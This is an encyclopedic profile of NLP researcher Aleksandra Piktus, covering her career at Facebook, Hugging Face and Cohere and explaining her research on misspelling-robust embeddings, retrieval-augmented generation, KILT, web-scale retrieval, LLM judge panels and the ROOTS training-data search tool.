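# Aleksandra Piktus: career and research on retrieval and training data

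## Education and career

Aleksandra Piktus is a research engineer in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. She has worked at Facebook, at Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets, and at Cohere, which builds language models for businesses. In January 2026 she completed a doctorate at Sapienza University of Rome. Her research, most of it done in teams, concerns the large collections of text that language models depend on. The ACL Anthology lists eleven of her computational linguistics papers from 2019 to 2023. Each has between six and 21 authors, and she is first author of three.

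A language model predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. After "the capital of France is", a good model assigns a high probability to "Paris" and a very low one to most other words. A program can produce sentences and whole documents by repeatedly picking a word, adding it to the text and running the model again. Large language models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers. They handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, while a rare or misspelled word is usually split into several.

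The model's adjustable numbers start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a computer runs the model over a corpus, a huge collection of text, most of it from the web. At each point it compares the model's prediction with the token that follows, then shifts the numbers slightly to make that token more probable. Developers measure corpora in tokens and call one full pass through the data an epoch. They usually follow pretraining with fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on examples of the tasks they care about. Pretraining needs no hand-made labels, so developers can use almost any text, and corpora grow far too large for anyone to read.

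### Facebook

Piktus started her career as a software engineer at Facebook, where, according to a biography from Sapienza University, she worked on search and on reducing the spread of misinformation. She then became a researcher at the London laboratory of Facebook AI Research (FAIR). A second biography, *Aleksandra Piktus*, from her Sapienza research group, gives the same sequence. Neither biography says when she joined Facebook or moved into research.

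The earliest available date for Piktus's career is May 2019, when the preprint *Misspelling Oblivious Word Embeddings* (Edizel, Ferreira and colleagues, 2019) listed her affiliation as Facebook AI, London. She is third author on the preprint and first author on the version in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference that June. Her co-author Fabrizio Silvestri, who later supervised her doctorate, had the same affiliation.

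The paper is about word embeddings, an older and simpler technology than large language models. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, 300 in this case, which can be pictured as the word's position in a space. Training places words with similar uses near each other. The standard method of the time, Word2Vec, learned an embedding for each word in its training text but had none for any other word, including many misspellings. Edizel and colleagues cite an estimate that misspellings appear in up to 15% of web searches.

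Adding misspellings to the training text does not solve the problem. Each error is so rare that its embedding would be poor, and adding artificial errors for every word would make the corpus too large to use. A Facebook program called fastText partly solved the problem, and two of its creators, Piotr Bojanowski and Edouard Grave, co-wrote the paper. fastText learns a vector for every short run of letters as well as for every word. The embedding of "banana" is the sum of the vector for the whole word and the vectors for all its fragments, such as "ban", "ana", "nan" and "bana". An unseen word therefore still gets an embedding from its fragments. But the most important fragments tend to be meaningful units such as stems, and a typing error in the middle of a stem destroys them.

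The new method, called MOE, keeps fastText's training objective and adds a second. The original objective uses pairs of words that occur near each other in the corpus. For each pair, the computer calculates a score *s*, the dot product of the two words' vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries), which is high when the vectors point the same way. It then calculates a penalty, log(1 + e^(−s)), which is close to zero for a high score and large for a very negative one. For random pairs, it flips the sign of the score, so a high score gives a large penalty. Reducing the total penalty moves the vectors of words that occur near each other closer together and those of random pairs further apart.

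The second objective applies the same penalty to pairs that consist of a misspelling and the correct word. Take "worjd" and "world". The computer adds up the vectors for the fragments of "worjd", such as "orj" and "rjd", and takes the dot product with the vector for "world". Lowering the penalty moves the fragments towards the right word, while random other words again serve as contrast. Other misspellings share these fragments, so they can benefit too. The full objective is a weighted sum:

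L = (1 − α) × L(fastText) + α × (|T| / |M|) × L(spelling)

Here |T| is the number of words in the corpus and |M| is the number of misspelling pairs. The corpus, English Wikipedia, had about 4.3 billion words, compared with 20 million misspelling pairs. The ratio, roughly 216, keeps the larger dataset from outweighing the smaller. The weight α sets how much spelling matters compared with meaning. When α = 0, the method is the same as fastText.

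To produce the 20 million pairs, the team wrote a program that makes human-like spelling errors. They took queries that users had corrected themselves from Facebook search logs and counted how often people typed one letter in place of another, given up to three preceding letters. The program then misspelled each vocabulary word a number of times equal to the square root of its frequency, so a word with 10,000 occurrences got 100 misspellings. The team released the dataset.

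In tests, MOE generally did better than fastText on misspelled text but worse on some text with few or no errors. One test measured how often the correct word was among a misspelling's nearest neighbours, and on 5,910 real pairs this happened more often as α rose. In a post for general readers, Facebook AI (2019) gave the example of "samallest", which had "smallest" among its three nearest neighbours under MOE but not among its nearest six under fastText. Another test compared distances between embeddings with human ratings of word similarity. On a standard set of word pairs, MOE did better than fastText when errors affected about a quarter of the letters or more, and worse when the words had few errors or none. On a set of rare words, a small α of 0.05 improved the results at every level of error. On correctly spelled analogies such as "Athens is to Greece as Berlin is to Germany", MOE did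 worse than fastText, which makes sense because only the fastText part of the objective trains the embeddings to capture meaning. When the first pair in each analogy contained errors, MOE at α = 0.01 scored over 67% better than fastText.

Some of the test misspellings had also appeared in training, which would inflate MOE's scores. The overlap was largest, about three quarters, in the lightly misspelled version of the standard set, where MOE did worse. Most of the errors in the heavily misspelled versions, where MOE did better, had not appeared in training, so its gains are unlikely to come from memorizing particular errors.

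The most practical test used the embeddings as input to a program that labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. The scores below are F1, a measure of accuracy out of 100.

| Training text | Test text | fastText | MOE, α = 0.05 | MOE, α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 94.33 | 94.25 | 90.91 |
| Correct | All words misspelled | 30.47 | 28.52 | 32.57 |
| 10% of words misspelled | All words misspelled | 65.70 | 68.92 | 61.36 |
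| All words misspelled | All words misspelled | 79.71 | 81.17 | 73.36 |

With a small α, the method barely lowered scores on correct text and added about three points in the case that Edizel and colleagues considered realistic, where a tenth of the training words had errors. It did not make up for training the labelling program on text without errors. Putting errors into a tenth of the training words helped far more than changing the embedding, raising fastText's own score from 30 to 66.

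Word embeddings of this kind soon lost ground to language models, which compute a new representation of a word from the sentence around it. Misspellings were a problem for these models too, and *Imputing Out-of-Vocabulary Embeddings with LOVE Makes Language Models Robust with Little Cost* (2022) cites the 2019 paper in addressing it. Piktus had turned to language models by November 2019, when she and her co-authors, again including Silvestri, released the preprint *How Decoding Strategies Affect the Verifiability of Generated Text* (Massarelli, Petroni and colleagues, 2019). They compared ways of choosing each next word from a model's probabilities. They called a sentence verifiable if Wikipedia could either support or contradict it, and judged sentences with an automatic fact-checker and human annotators. Choosing words partly at random made the text less repetitive but harder to verify,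 while keeping to the most probable sequences made it more repetitive but easier to verify. The team proposed a hybrid that did better on both counts than the earlier methods.

In 2020 Piktus returned to misinformation, the subject of her earlier engineering work, publishing *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* with Angela Fan and six other colleagues. Their system breaks a claim into questions, searches the web and writes answers for a human fact-checker to read before checking the claim. According to the ACL Anthology, these briefs raised the accuracy of paid online workers by 10% and cut the time volunteers needed by around 20%. The rest of her work at FAIR focused on retrieval. She contributed to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant passages and gives them to a model before the model answers, and to KILT, a benchmark for tasks that people could not do without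 looking things up.

### Hugging Face and Cohere

Piktus moved to Hugging Face around the middle of 2022, probably by late June. Her profile on the company's site, *Aleksandra Piktus*, includes an article dated 28 June 2022, "Announcing Evaluation on the Hub". *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI*, a July 2022 preprint by Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues (2022), still lists her affiliation as Meta AI, the new name of Facebook's AI division. Researchers often publish under the affiliation they had while doing the work.

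The article announced Evaluation on the Hub, a service that let users choose a model and a dataset and start a test from a web page. Hugging Face's website, the Hub, already held tens of thousands of models, but anyone who wanted to compare two of them on the same data had to write code, and small differences in how people calculate a score can make results impossible to compare. Weights & Biases noted in *Hugging Face Announces Evaluation On The Hub*, on the day of the launch, that datasets also had leaderboards of the models that users had tested on them.

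*Evaluate & Evaluation on the Hub* (Von Werra, Tunstall and colleagues, 2022) described the service more fully that December, with Piktus sixth of ten authors. The team paired the service with Evaluate, a free software library of over 50 measures. Each measure has a single reference implementation and its own documentation, so two teams who report the same measure have calculated it in the same way. People could run tests on more than 75,000 models and 11,000 datasets through the service, but these figures don't show how many tests they ran.

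Hugging Face has since moved to other tools. Its current guide, *Evaluate on the Hub*, presents LightEval, a library specifically for large language models. In February 2026 the company launched Community Evals, which works differently from the 2022 service. Datasets can host their own leaderboards and collect scores that model repositories already contain, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026).

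By February 2023 Piktus had begun her doctorate alongside her job. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a search engine for the training data of the language model BLOOM, lists both Hugging Face and Sapienza as her affiliations. One co-author, Yacine Jernite, had also worked with her on KILT. He had made the same move between companies, from a postdoctoral post at FAIR in New York to Hugging Face, according to a biography in the ACLU's *News & Commentary written by Yacine Jernite*.

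Piktus joined Cohere between then and April 2024, the date of the earliest paper that lists her with a Cohere affiliation. That paper, *Replacing Judges with Juries* by Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), is about using language models to grade other models' answers. Patrick Lewis, a frequent co-author from her Facebook years, also co-wrote it. Her research group describes her as a research engineer at Cohere who specialises in retrieval augmentation. She was still contributing to the company's work in the period before April 2025, when it published *Command A*, by Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2025), a report on the model of that name. The reference list of *AEyeDE* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, includes her among the report's authors.

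### Doctorate

A biography on Sapienza University's website describes Piktus as a second-year doctoral student in data science and places her at Cohere. A later Sapienza page, *Aleksandra Piktus*, lists her as a graduate of the 38th cycle, the university's number for her year's intake, and names no employer. No reliable public source gives her earlier degrees or confirms her current job.

Silvestri supervised her thesis, *Unstructured data for large language models* (Piktus, 2026), which is dated 28 January 2026, almost seven years after the misspelling paper. It is 125 pages long and free to read. According to the abstract, it studies the ordinary running text, mostly from the web, that developers use to build these models. Piktus distinguishes two roles for this text. As a source of knowledge, it stays outside the model, and a program searches it for passages when someone asks a question.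 As pretraining data, it shapes the model's adjustable numbers during training, and the finished model runs without it.

Piktus's argument has three parts. She first sets out to show that retrieval from large web corpora improves performance on open-domain tasks, which are not limited to one subject area, and presents this as a step towards assistants that help people with problems that require a lot of knowledge. She then turns to pretraining text and to tools that let researchers examine collections too large to read. Finally, she considers ways to keep enlarging models when data is limited, anticipating a time when all the public text on the web "may no longer suffice".

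Sapienza's graduate page lists five papers besides her thesis, all from 2023. Three describe search engines for text collections or software for building such engines, which fits the second part of the thesis. The other two, on models for Finnish and on training with limited data, fit the third part. None covers the subject of the first part, which is supplying a model with passages when it answers. She had published on that subject at Facebook before she enrolled.

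## Retrieval research at Meta AI and Cohere

Four of the retrieval papers Piktus co-wrote at Facebook AI Research from 2020 to 2022 belong to one line of work, which began with searching Wikipedia and moved on to searching the web. Fabio Petroni, Patrick Lewis and Sebastian Riedel co-wrote all four with her.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

Without an outside source, a language model can use only the facts stored in its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Developers cannot easily correct or add to those facts, and readers cannot see where an answer came from. The model may also produce plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) added a second store of knowledge, made up of ordinary text kept outside the model. Piktus is third of the 12 authors, and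 the main text does not list their individual contributions.

The store was a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, which the team cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. To search it they used DPR, a retriever made of two neural networks. One turns each passage into a vector, and the other does the same for the question. The dot product of the two vectors gives the passage a score, and the retriever converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

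p(z | x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x))

Here x is the question, z is a passage, and q(x) and d(z) are their vectors. The system calculates the passage vectors in advance, so a new question requires only one new vector and a fast search for the best matches. During training, the system kept the top five or ten passages.

The generator, which writes the answer, was BART, a language model with about 400 million parameters. It takes the question joined to a single passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Ten passages therefore lead to ten different probabilities for the same answer, and the system combines them in a weighted sum:

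p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) × Π_i p(y_i | x, z, y_1 … y_(i−1))

The answer is y, and y_i is its i-th token. The product, Π, gives the probability of the whole answer given one passage, and the sum, Σ, runs over the retrieved passages. The result is approximate because the sum leaves out the millions of passages with lower scores.

Lewis and colleagues called this version RAG-Sequence. It assumes that one passage accounts for the entire answer. Their other version, RAG-Token, takes the sum separately at every token, so that different passages can supply different parts:

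p(y | x) ≈ Π_i Σ_z p(z | x) × p(y_i | x, z, y_1 … y_(i−1))

Suppose the right answer names two novels, and each of two passages mentions only one of them. Passage A, weighted 0.6, gives the first title a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1. Passage B, weighted 0.4, reverses those probabilities. If each title is a single token, RAG-Sequence gives the full answer a probability of 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.09. RAG-Token gives it 0.58 × 0.42, or about 0.24. Similarly, when the system wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, one passage had the most influence on the title "The Sun Also Rises" and another on "A Farewell to Arms". RAG-Token did better on quiz clues, while RAG-Sequence was slightly ahead on three of four question-answering datasets.

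The team trained the system on questions and answers, without telling it which passages to retrieve. Training raises the probability of the correct answer. Passages that make this answer likely contribute more to that probability, so training shifts the question's vector towards them. The passage vectors stayed fixed, because updating them would have meant repeatedly recalculating all 21 million. However, the retriever started from DPR, which had already been trained on labelled passages for two of the test datasets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

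The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched a reference answer. T5 is a Google language model, here with 11 billion parameters.

| System | Retrieves text? | Natural Questions | TriviaQA, Wikipedia test set | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | No | 34.5 | 50.1 | 37.4 |
| T5 with extra training on names and dates | No | 36.6 | 60.5 | 44.7 |
| RAG-Token | Yes | 44.1 | 66.1 | 45.5 |
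| RAG-Sequence | Yes | 44.5 | 68.0 | 45.2 |

RAG had only 626 million trainable parameters, about one-eighteenth as many as T5, though it also needed the Wikipedia index. It beat the better T5 model by about eight points on Natural Questions but by less than one on WebQuestions. An earlier system that copied its answers from DPR's passages scored lower than RAG on Natural Questions, at 41.5, so retrieval alone does not explain all of RAG's results.

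A test with world leaders showed more directly that the answers depended on the text. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 leadership positions that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each one. It correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 version of Wikipedia, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 version. When the Wikipedia version and the leaders were from different years, accuracy fell to 12% or less. Replacing the text had updated the system's answers without retraining.

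The 2020 models are now far out of date, but the method has spread beyond them. A University of Basel course (2025) teaches RAG as a way to answer questions about current facts, product details, company policies and personal meeting notes, none of which a model could reliably have learned in training. The term has also become broader. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) applies it to systems that add relevant outside knowledge to a model's input, whether or not the retriever and generator were trained together. *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques* (2026) cites work on versions for radiology and images, and on attacks that corrupt the text a system retrieves. Coman (2025), in *Text-Graph Encoders and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, lists limited retrieval coverage and slow generation among the weaknesses of current RAG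 systems in conversation.

### KILT

In 2020, testing one retrieval system on several tasks often meant building a new index for each dataset, because each had its own version of Wikipedia or a different text collection altogether. This also made it hard to tell whether a system did better because of its design or because of the text it searched. *KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) tied 11 datasets to a single copy of Wikipedia from 1 August 2019, with 5.9 million articles. Piktus is second of 13 authors, and the main text again has no breakdown of contributions.

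The datasets cover five kinds of task: answering questions, checking claims, holding an informed conversation, working out which Wikipedia page a name refers to, and filling in facts such as where Albert Einstein studied. Each example has an answer and the passage that supports it. To move an example to the 2019 copy, a program found the same page, allowing for changes of title, and selected the text closest in wording to the original evidence. The team removed answers with poor matches from the evaluation data, which reduced that data by 18% on average, excluding the name-matching task. Because every remaining question has an answer in Wikipedia, KILT does not test whether a system can recognise a question it cannot answer.

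A system can give the right answer from memory or by luck while retrieving an irrelevant page. KILT therefore has a second set of scores, in which an answer earns credit only if the system also retrieves the right evidence. If an example requires R pages, the system's top R results must include all of them. For most datasets R is one, so the top result must be the right page.

Under this rule, RAG's accuracy fell from 44.4% to 32.7% on Natural Questions, from 71.3% to 38.1% on TriviaQA, and from 27.0% to 3.2% on HotpotQA, where each question requires two pages. Some of the rejected answers may have had good support, because Wikipedia often repeats a fact on several pages and the dataset may list only one. Petroni and colleagues paid online workers to look for more supporting pages, which raised the average for Natural Questions from one page to 1.57. The rule can also be too lenient, because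 it checks that a system returned the right page but not that the answer came from it. The team acknowledged that a different system could even have supplied the page.

KILT also showed that retrieval did not help on every task. On ELI5, whose questions call for long explanations, BART alone scored 20.6 and RAG scored 14.1. The scores measured overlap in wording with a reference answer, which is a poor guide to whether an explanation is correct.

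### Sphere and Side

Wikipedia is convenient for experiments because it is fairly small, tidy and accurate, but it leaves out a great deal. In *The Web Is Your Oyster*, Piktus, Petroni and colleagues (2021) cited Joëlle Sambi Nzeba, an award-winning writer who had no Wikipedia page at the time. They built Sphere, a searchable collection of 134 million web documents in 906 million passages, about 40 times as many passages as in KILT's Wikipedia. Piktus is the first of the paper's 13 authors and its contact, which makes it the clearest case of her taking a leading role in this research.

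The documents came from an August 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team kept English pages that software had rated in the highest of three quality tiers, and left out Wikipedia's own site. They built one index for keyword search and another for neural search with DPR. The neural index was 1.9 terabytes, too large for a typical server, so they wrote software to spread it over several machines. They released both indexes and the software so that researchers would not have to depend on commercial search engines they could not inspect.

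They then repeated most of the KILT tests with Sphere in place of Wikipedia. Sphere was at a disadvantage because KILT contains only questions that can be answered from Wikipedia, but its best score on TriviaQA was 78.2%, against 72.7% for the same kind of system with Wikipedia. The two were level on fact checking. On one of the fact-filling datasets, Sphere scored 43.9%, against 74.0% for Wikipedia, which Piktus and colleagues attributed to gaps in Sphere's coverage of rare topics. Adding retrieval from Sphere to a model that had none also raised its scores on eight of nine tests of common sense, although most of the gains were small.

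Keyword search did better than neural search on most of the Sphere tests, the opposite of what earlier studies had found with Wikipedia. Piktus and colleagues suspected that the cause was how they had trained the neural retriever. Nobody had labelled the right web passages, so they had counted a passage as relevant if it contained the answer, even though some passages contain the right word by coincidence. The neural retriever's top result was often good, and it beat keyword search when the answering model used only the top result. But the model normally used 100 passages, and the neural retriever's other results seemed to be worse.

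The team estimated that over 5% of Sphere's passages were Wikipedia text copied onto other websites, and that these copies covered 47% of Wikipedia's passages. The results therefore do not show how well the web would perform without any of Wikipedia's text. In some tests, Sphere still matched or beat Wikipedia after the team removed text that resembled Wikipedia's.

Sphere then became the search index for Side, a system for improving Wikipedia's references. Petroni and colleagues described Side in a July 2022 preprint, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study on 19 October 2023, according to Scientific American. Piktus is third of the preprint's 13 authors, after Petroni and Samuel Broscheit, who contributed equally. In *AI validates quality of sources on Wikipedia*, Osman names Petroni and Broscheit as the study's leaders.

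Side starts from a sentence with a citation. One model uses the sentence and the text around it to write a keyword query, while another turns them into a vector for neural search. Each search returns 100 passages from Sphere. A third model, the verification engine, compares the claim with each passage and scores how well the passage supports it. It scores the existing source the same way, and each document's score is that of its best passage. If a document from Sphere scores higher than the existing source, Side suggests it as a replacement. A low score for the existing source also flags the citation for editors to check.

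The team trained the verification engine on millions of existing citations to rank the page that Wikipedia cited above other search results. Some of those citations were bad, but the team expected the good ones to outweigh them. To test the engine, they mixed citations that editors had marked as failing to support their claims with citations from Wikipedia's best articles. When set to flag few citations, the engine caught 15% of the failed ones, and about 90% of those it flagged had failed. Flagging short web addresses, such as a newspaper's home page, also worked surprisingly well.

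Petroni and colleagues then asked paid online workers to compare the two sources, without knowing which was which, for 2,016 claims where Side had scored its own suggestion higher. For the tenth of citations that Side ranked weakest, the workers preferred its suggestion 70% of the time. But they often disagreed with each other, and they saw only one passage from each source. When the team re-examined 136 Wikipedia sources in which the workers had found no evidence, only 41% had none, and 30% fully supported the claim.

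In a smaller test, 43 Wikipedia users, who could read the full sources, made 106 judgements on citations that Side had scored poorly. They chose the existing citation 16% of the time, Side's top suggestion 26% of the time, and neither about 39% of the time. In this small sample, Side was therefore better at finding weak citations than at replacing them.

The version in the preprint worked only in English and only with web pages, though Wikipedia also cites books and other material. It treated every claim as verifiable, so when it found no support, the claim could be false or Sphere could lack the right page. Human editors still made the decision, and Meta said it hoped to eventually build a platform to help them find and fix citation problems.

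### Grading answers at Cohere

Exact matching, the measure used in the RAG tests, becomes unreliable when models answer in their own words. At Cohere, Verga and colleagues noticed that it penalised the company's Command models for writing dates in the British or Canadian style. Many developers had started using a large language model as a judge instead, usually OpenAI's GPT-4, but this was expensive, and such judges tend to favour their own answers. The Cohere team tried a panel of three smaller models from different companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Piktus is fifth of the paper's nine authors and Lewis is last.

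For factual questions, each judge receives the question, a reference answer, the answer to grade and examples of good and bad answers. It marks the answer correct or incorrect, and the panel adopts the verdict with the most votes. For open-ended conversation, the judges compare two answers on a five-point scale, and the panel averages their scores.

The team compared these verdicts with those of Cohere's human annotators on the KILT versions of three datasets. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

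κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often the two graders agree and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90% of answers and chance would produce 50%, kappa is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.651 | 0.827 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
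| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets, but it was hardly better than its best member, and on HotpotQA Haiku alone did slightly better. The panel's advantage was consistency, so a developer would not need to know in advance which judge suited a dataset. GPT-4's poor result on Natural Questions was partly due to the instructions. When the team added an instruction not to overthink, its kappa rose from 0.627 to 0.725. The team suspected that GPT-4 had been judging the reference answers against its own knowledge instead of only comparing them with the model's answers.

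The gap between the panel's accuracy scores and the human ones also varied less from one model to another, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5. On one dataset, each judge graded its own answers most generously. At the prices of the time, the panel was seven to eight times cheaper than GPT-4 Turbo, costing $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $30. Verga and colleagues did not test the panel on mathematics or reasoning, and left open how to choose the best members.

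Later work casts doubt on how much panels improve accuracy, though not on the savings from using smaller models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine leading models on judging how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The models made so many of the same mistakes that together they provided only about as much information as two independent votes. The best single judge always matched or beat the panel, much as Haiku did on HotpotQA. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) examines a different voting rule, in which a committee accepts database code only if every judge approves it. This rule suits cases where a wrong approval would be harmful.

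Piktus's part in Cohere's Command A model is harder to determine. The 2025 report (Aakanksha et al.) lists its authors alphabetically under the name "Team Cohere", so the order doesn't show what each person did. Piktus specialises in retrieval augmentation, but that doesn't establish which part of the model she worked on.

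## Making training data searchable

At Facebook, Piktus helped build systems that search text to answer questions. At Hugging Face, she used similar methods to build search engines for the text that models learn from. The first was the ROOTS Search Tool, which covers the training data of the language model BLOOM.

### BigScience, BLOOM and ROOTS

BigScience, a one-year research collaboration that Hugging Face coordinated from May 2021, produced BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. More than 1,000 people from 60 countries took part. They aimed to build a multilingual model that other researchers could study, according to *BigScience* (2022), a case study by Christopher Akiki, Yacine Jernite and five colleagues. Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2023) write in *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* that participants wanted the model to match OpenAI's GPT-3 in size but to have better documented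 training data. Most developers of large models did not release their training data.

The resulting corpus, ROOTS, holds 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 natural and 13 programming languages. English makes up 30% of it, Simplified Chinese 16% and French 13%, while the Niger-Congo languages of Africa make up less than half a gigabyte. About 62% of the text came from sources that participants chose and documented, partly at events with groups such as Masakhane, a network of African researchers. The other 38% came from OSCAR, a collection of web pages. The team added OSCAR because earlier models had relied on similar text, which made comparison easier, and because they were about a third short of the data they needed to make the best use of their computing time. Native speakers tuned the filters that removed spam and other junk from OSCAR. These filters cut 5% of the Basque documents and 49% of the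 Bengali ones.

Laurençon and colleagues acknowledged that using OSCAR conflicted with the project's commitment to consent and privacy. Nobody could realistically identify everyone who had written its pages and ask for permission.

Jernite, who coordinated data research within BigScience, according to the ACLU, led the work on a plan for handling such problems. Jernite, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*, divided the work among six kinds of participant:

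| Participant | Role |
|---|---|
| Rights-holders | Decide whether to share their text |
| Providers | Supply text, for example from an archive or a newspaper |
| Hosts | Store the text and control access to it |
| Modelers | Use the text for research or to train models |
| Data Stewardship Organization | Brings the other groups together and offers standard agreements |
| Helpers | Give legal advice and represent people whom the data affects |

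Binding agreements would link providers, hosts and modelers, and each agreement would carry over the restrictions of the one before. If people found private information about themselves in a host's collection that they had not agreed to share, the host would have to remove it. Modelers could not share their copies, and might have to replace them after a fixed time so that deleted text would eventually disappear from them too. Unrestricted downloads would defeat the purpose, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. But research teams who fetch the data at different times may not be able to repeat each other's experiments exactly.

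BigScience carried out only part of this plan. It made agreements with some of the organisations that held the data, documented the data's sources and limited access. In June 2022, Jernite, Pai and colleagues were still building the organisation meant to manage the corpus after the project (*Social Context of LLMs*, 2022). BigScience could distribute 223 of the 498 datasets in ROOTS, according to *BLOOM* (2022), and researchers had to apply for access to the whole corpus. Even so, *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), which surveys 14 open model projects, credits BigScience with pioneering governance and licensing norms for open language models.

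### How the ROOTS Search Tool works

ROOTS was hard to inspect even with access to its files, and people outside the project had no simple way to check whether it contained their own writing. Piktus and seven co-authors, including Akiki and Jernite, built a search engine for it that anyone could use from a web page.

The team first cut 598 million documents into 2.17 billion snippets of at most 128 words. The longest document, at 282,571 words, produced more than 2,200 snippets. Short snippets are easier to compare, and they protect the corpus because a user who sees only 128 words at a time has no practical way to reassemble it.

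They then built 13 keyword indexes with Pyserini, a free toolkit for search research. Ten cover single languages, two cover the Indic and Niger-Congo language groups, and one covers all the programming languages. Each index lists the snippets that contain each word, like the index at the back of a book. Together the indexes take up 2.5 terabytes, more than the text itself. For some languages, the software reduces words to a basic form, so a search for "climates" can find "climate". For others, including Vietnamese and Basque, it only splits the text at spaces, which makes searches less effective.

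A common word may appear in millions of snippets, so the tool has to rank them. It uses BM25, a standard formula that adds up a score for each word in the query. A snippet scores higher if it contains the word more often, if the word is rare in the index, and if the snippet is short:

score(q, s) = Σ_w IDF(w) × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / A))

IDF(w) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

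Here q is the query, s is the snippet, and the sum runs over each word w in the query. The word w appears f times in the snippet, which has length L, and the average snippet length is A. The index has N snippets, n of which contain w. The constants k and b control how much repetition and length matter.

Suppose an index has a million snippets. A word found in 1,000 of them has an IDF of about 6.9, and a word found in half of them has an IDF of about 0.7, so the rarer word counts about ten times as much. Each repeat of a word within a snippet adds less than the one before. If k is 1.2, a common setting, and the snippet is of average length, one occurrence multiplies the IDF by 1, two by about 1.4 and ten by less than 2. A spam page therefore gains little by repeating a word hundreds of times.

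BM25 matches words rather than meanings, so a search for "doctor" can miss a snippet about a "physician". Even so, keyword search beat neural search on most of the Sphere tests.

Putting a query in quotation marks starts an exact search, which uses a different structure called a suffix array. To build one, a program sorts every position in the text alphabetically by the text that starts there. For "banana", the sorted order is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". The two entries that begin with "ana" are next to each other, so the program can find and count both occurrences without reading the rest of the text. Because the list is sorted, each comparison rules out half of the remaining entries, and about 41 comparisons are enough for a list of 1.6 trillion. The tool has one suffix array for the whole corpus, in all languages. It reports the total number of matches and shows each with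 some surrounding words.

Before displaying a result, the tool looks for personal details such as email addresses and covers them with coloured labels. BigScience had removed many of these details from OSCAR before training BLOOM, but the stored corpus still contained them. The labels let users see that a page had exposed someone's address without showing them the address. Each result also has an identifier that traces it to a document in ROOTS. Users can flag a result and explain why they think it violates someone's privacy or copyright.

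In the February 2023 preprint, Piktus and colleagues called the tool the first principled effort to make an existing language model's training corpus searchable. The Allen Institute for AI already had a search page for C4, a web corpus that Google had used to train T5. In the version published that July, Piktus and colleagues claimed only that their tool was the first to offer both keyword and exact search.

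### Using the tool to study BLOOM

Language models can memorize passages and repeat them word for word. BLOOM correctly completed Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, but not a line from *Macbeth* that begins "I am in this earthly world". Piktus and colleagues found at least 47 sources for the first passage in ROOTS and at least seven for the second, so BLOOM had the chance to learn both. The difference fits earlier research showing that models are more likely to memorize text that appears many times, although two quotations are too few to show how many copies a model needs.

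The team also used the *Macbeth* line to examine whether BLOOM's writing was original. BLOOM had continued the line with "is to do good, and to do good is to do harm". That wording does not appear in ROOTS, so BLOOM had not copied it, but dozens of passages mention good and harm close together, often in the phrase "do more harm than good". Piktus and colleagues thought these passages were the likely indirect sources, though the search could not confirm this.

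Copies in the training data can also make test scores misleading, because a model that has seen a benchmark's questions may score well from memory rather than ability. The paper cites a Twitter post reporting that someone had used the tool to find that developers should not test BLOOM on XNLI, a benchmark in several languages that asks how two sentences relate. The paper does not report how many XNLI questions were in ROOTS. Developers can try to remove known benchmarks before training, but that does not help with benchmarks that outsiders choose later. A search tool lets those outsiders check a sample of the questions themselves.

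In another test, the team gave BLOOM the prompt "Two Muslims walked into...", which other researchers had used to expose bias in GPT-3. Four of BLOOM's ten continuations mentioned guns or death, compared with a reported 66% for GPT-3. The team then searched ROOTS for "Two Muslims" and found many passages about violence or terrorism in OSCAR, but more varied ones in Wikipedia and academic papers. OSCAR's web text is therefore a plausible source of the bias, though confirming this would take another experiment, such as training a similar model without those passages.

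Other searches turned up errors and gaps. At least five snippets from OSCAR falsely claimed that Barack Obama was born in Kenya. ROOTS mentions the death of Queen Elizabeth 231 times, but these mentions concern Elizabeth I, who died in 1603, so BLOOM could not have learned from them that Elizabeth II died in 2022. The team also found some Danish and Ukrainian text, though neither language is among the 46 official ones, which matters to anyone testing BLOOM on a language it has supposedly never seen.

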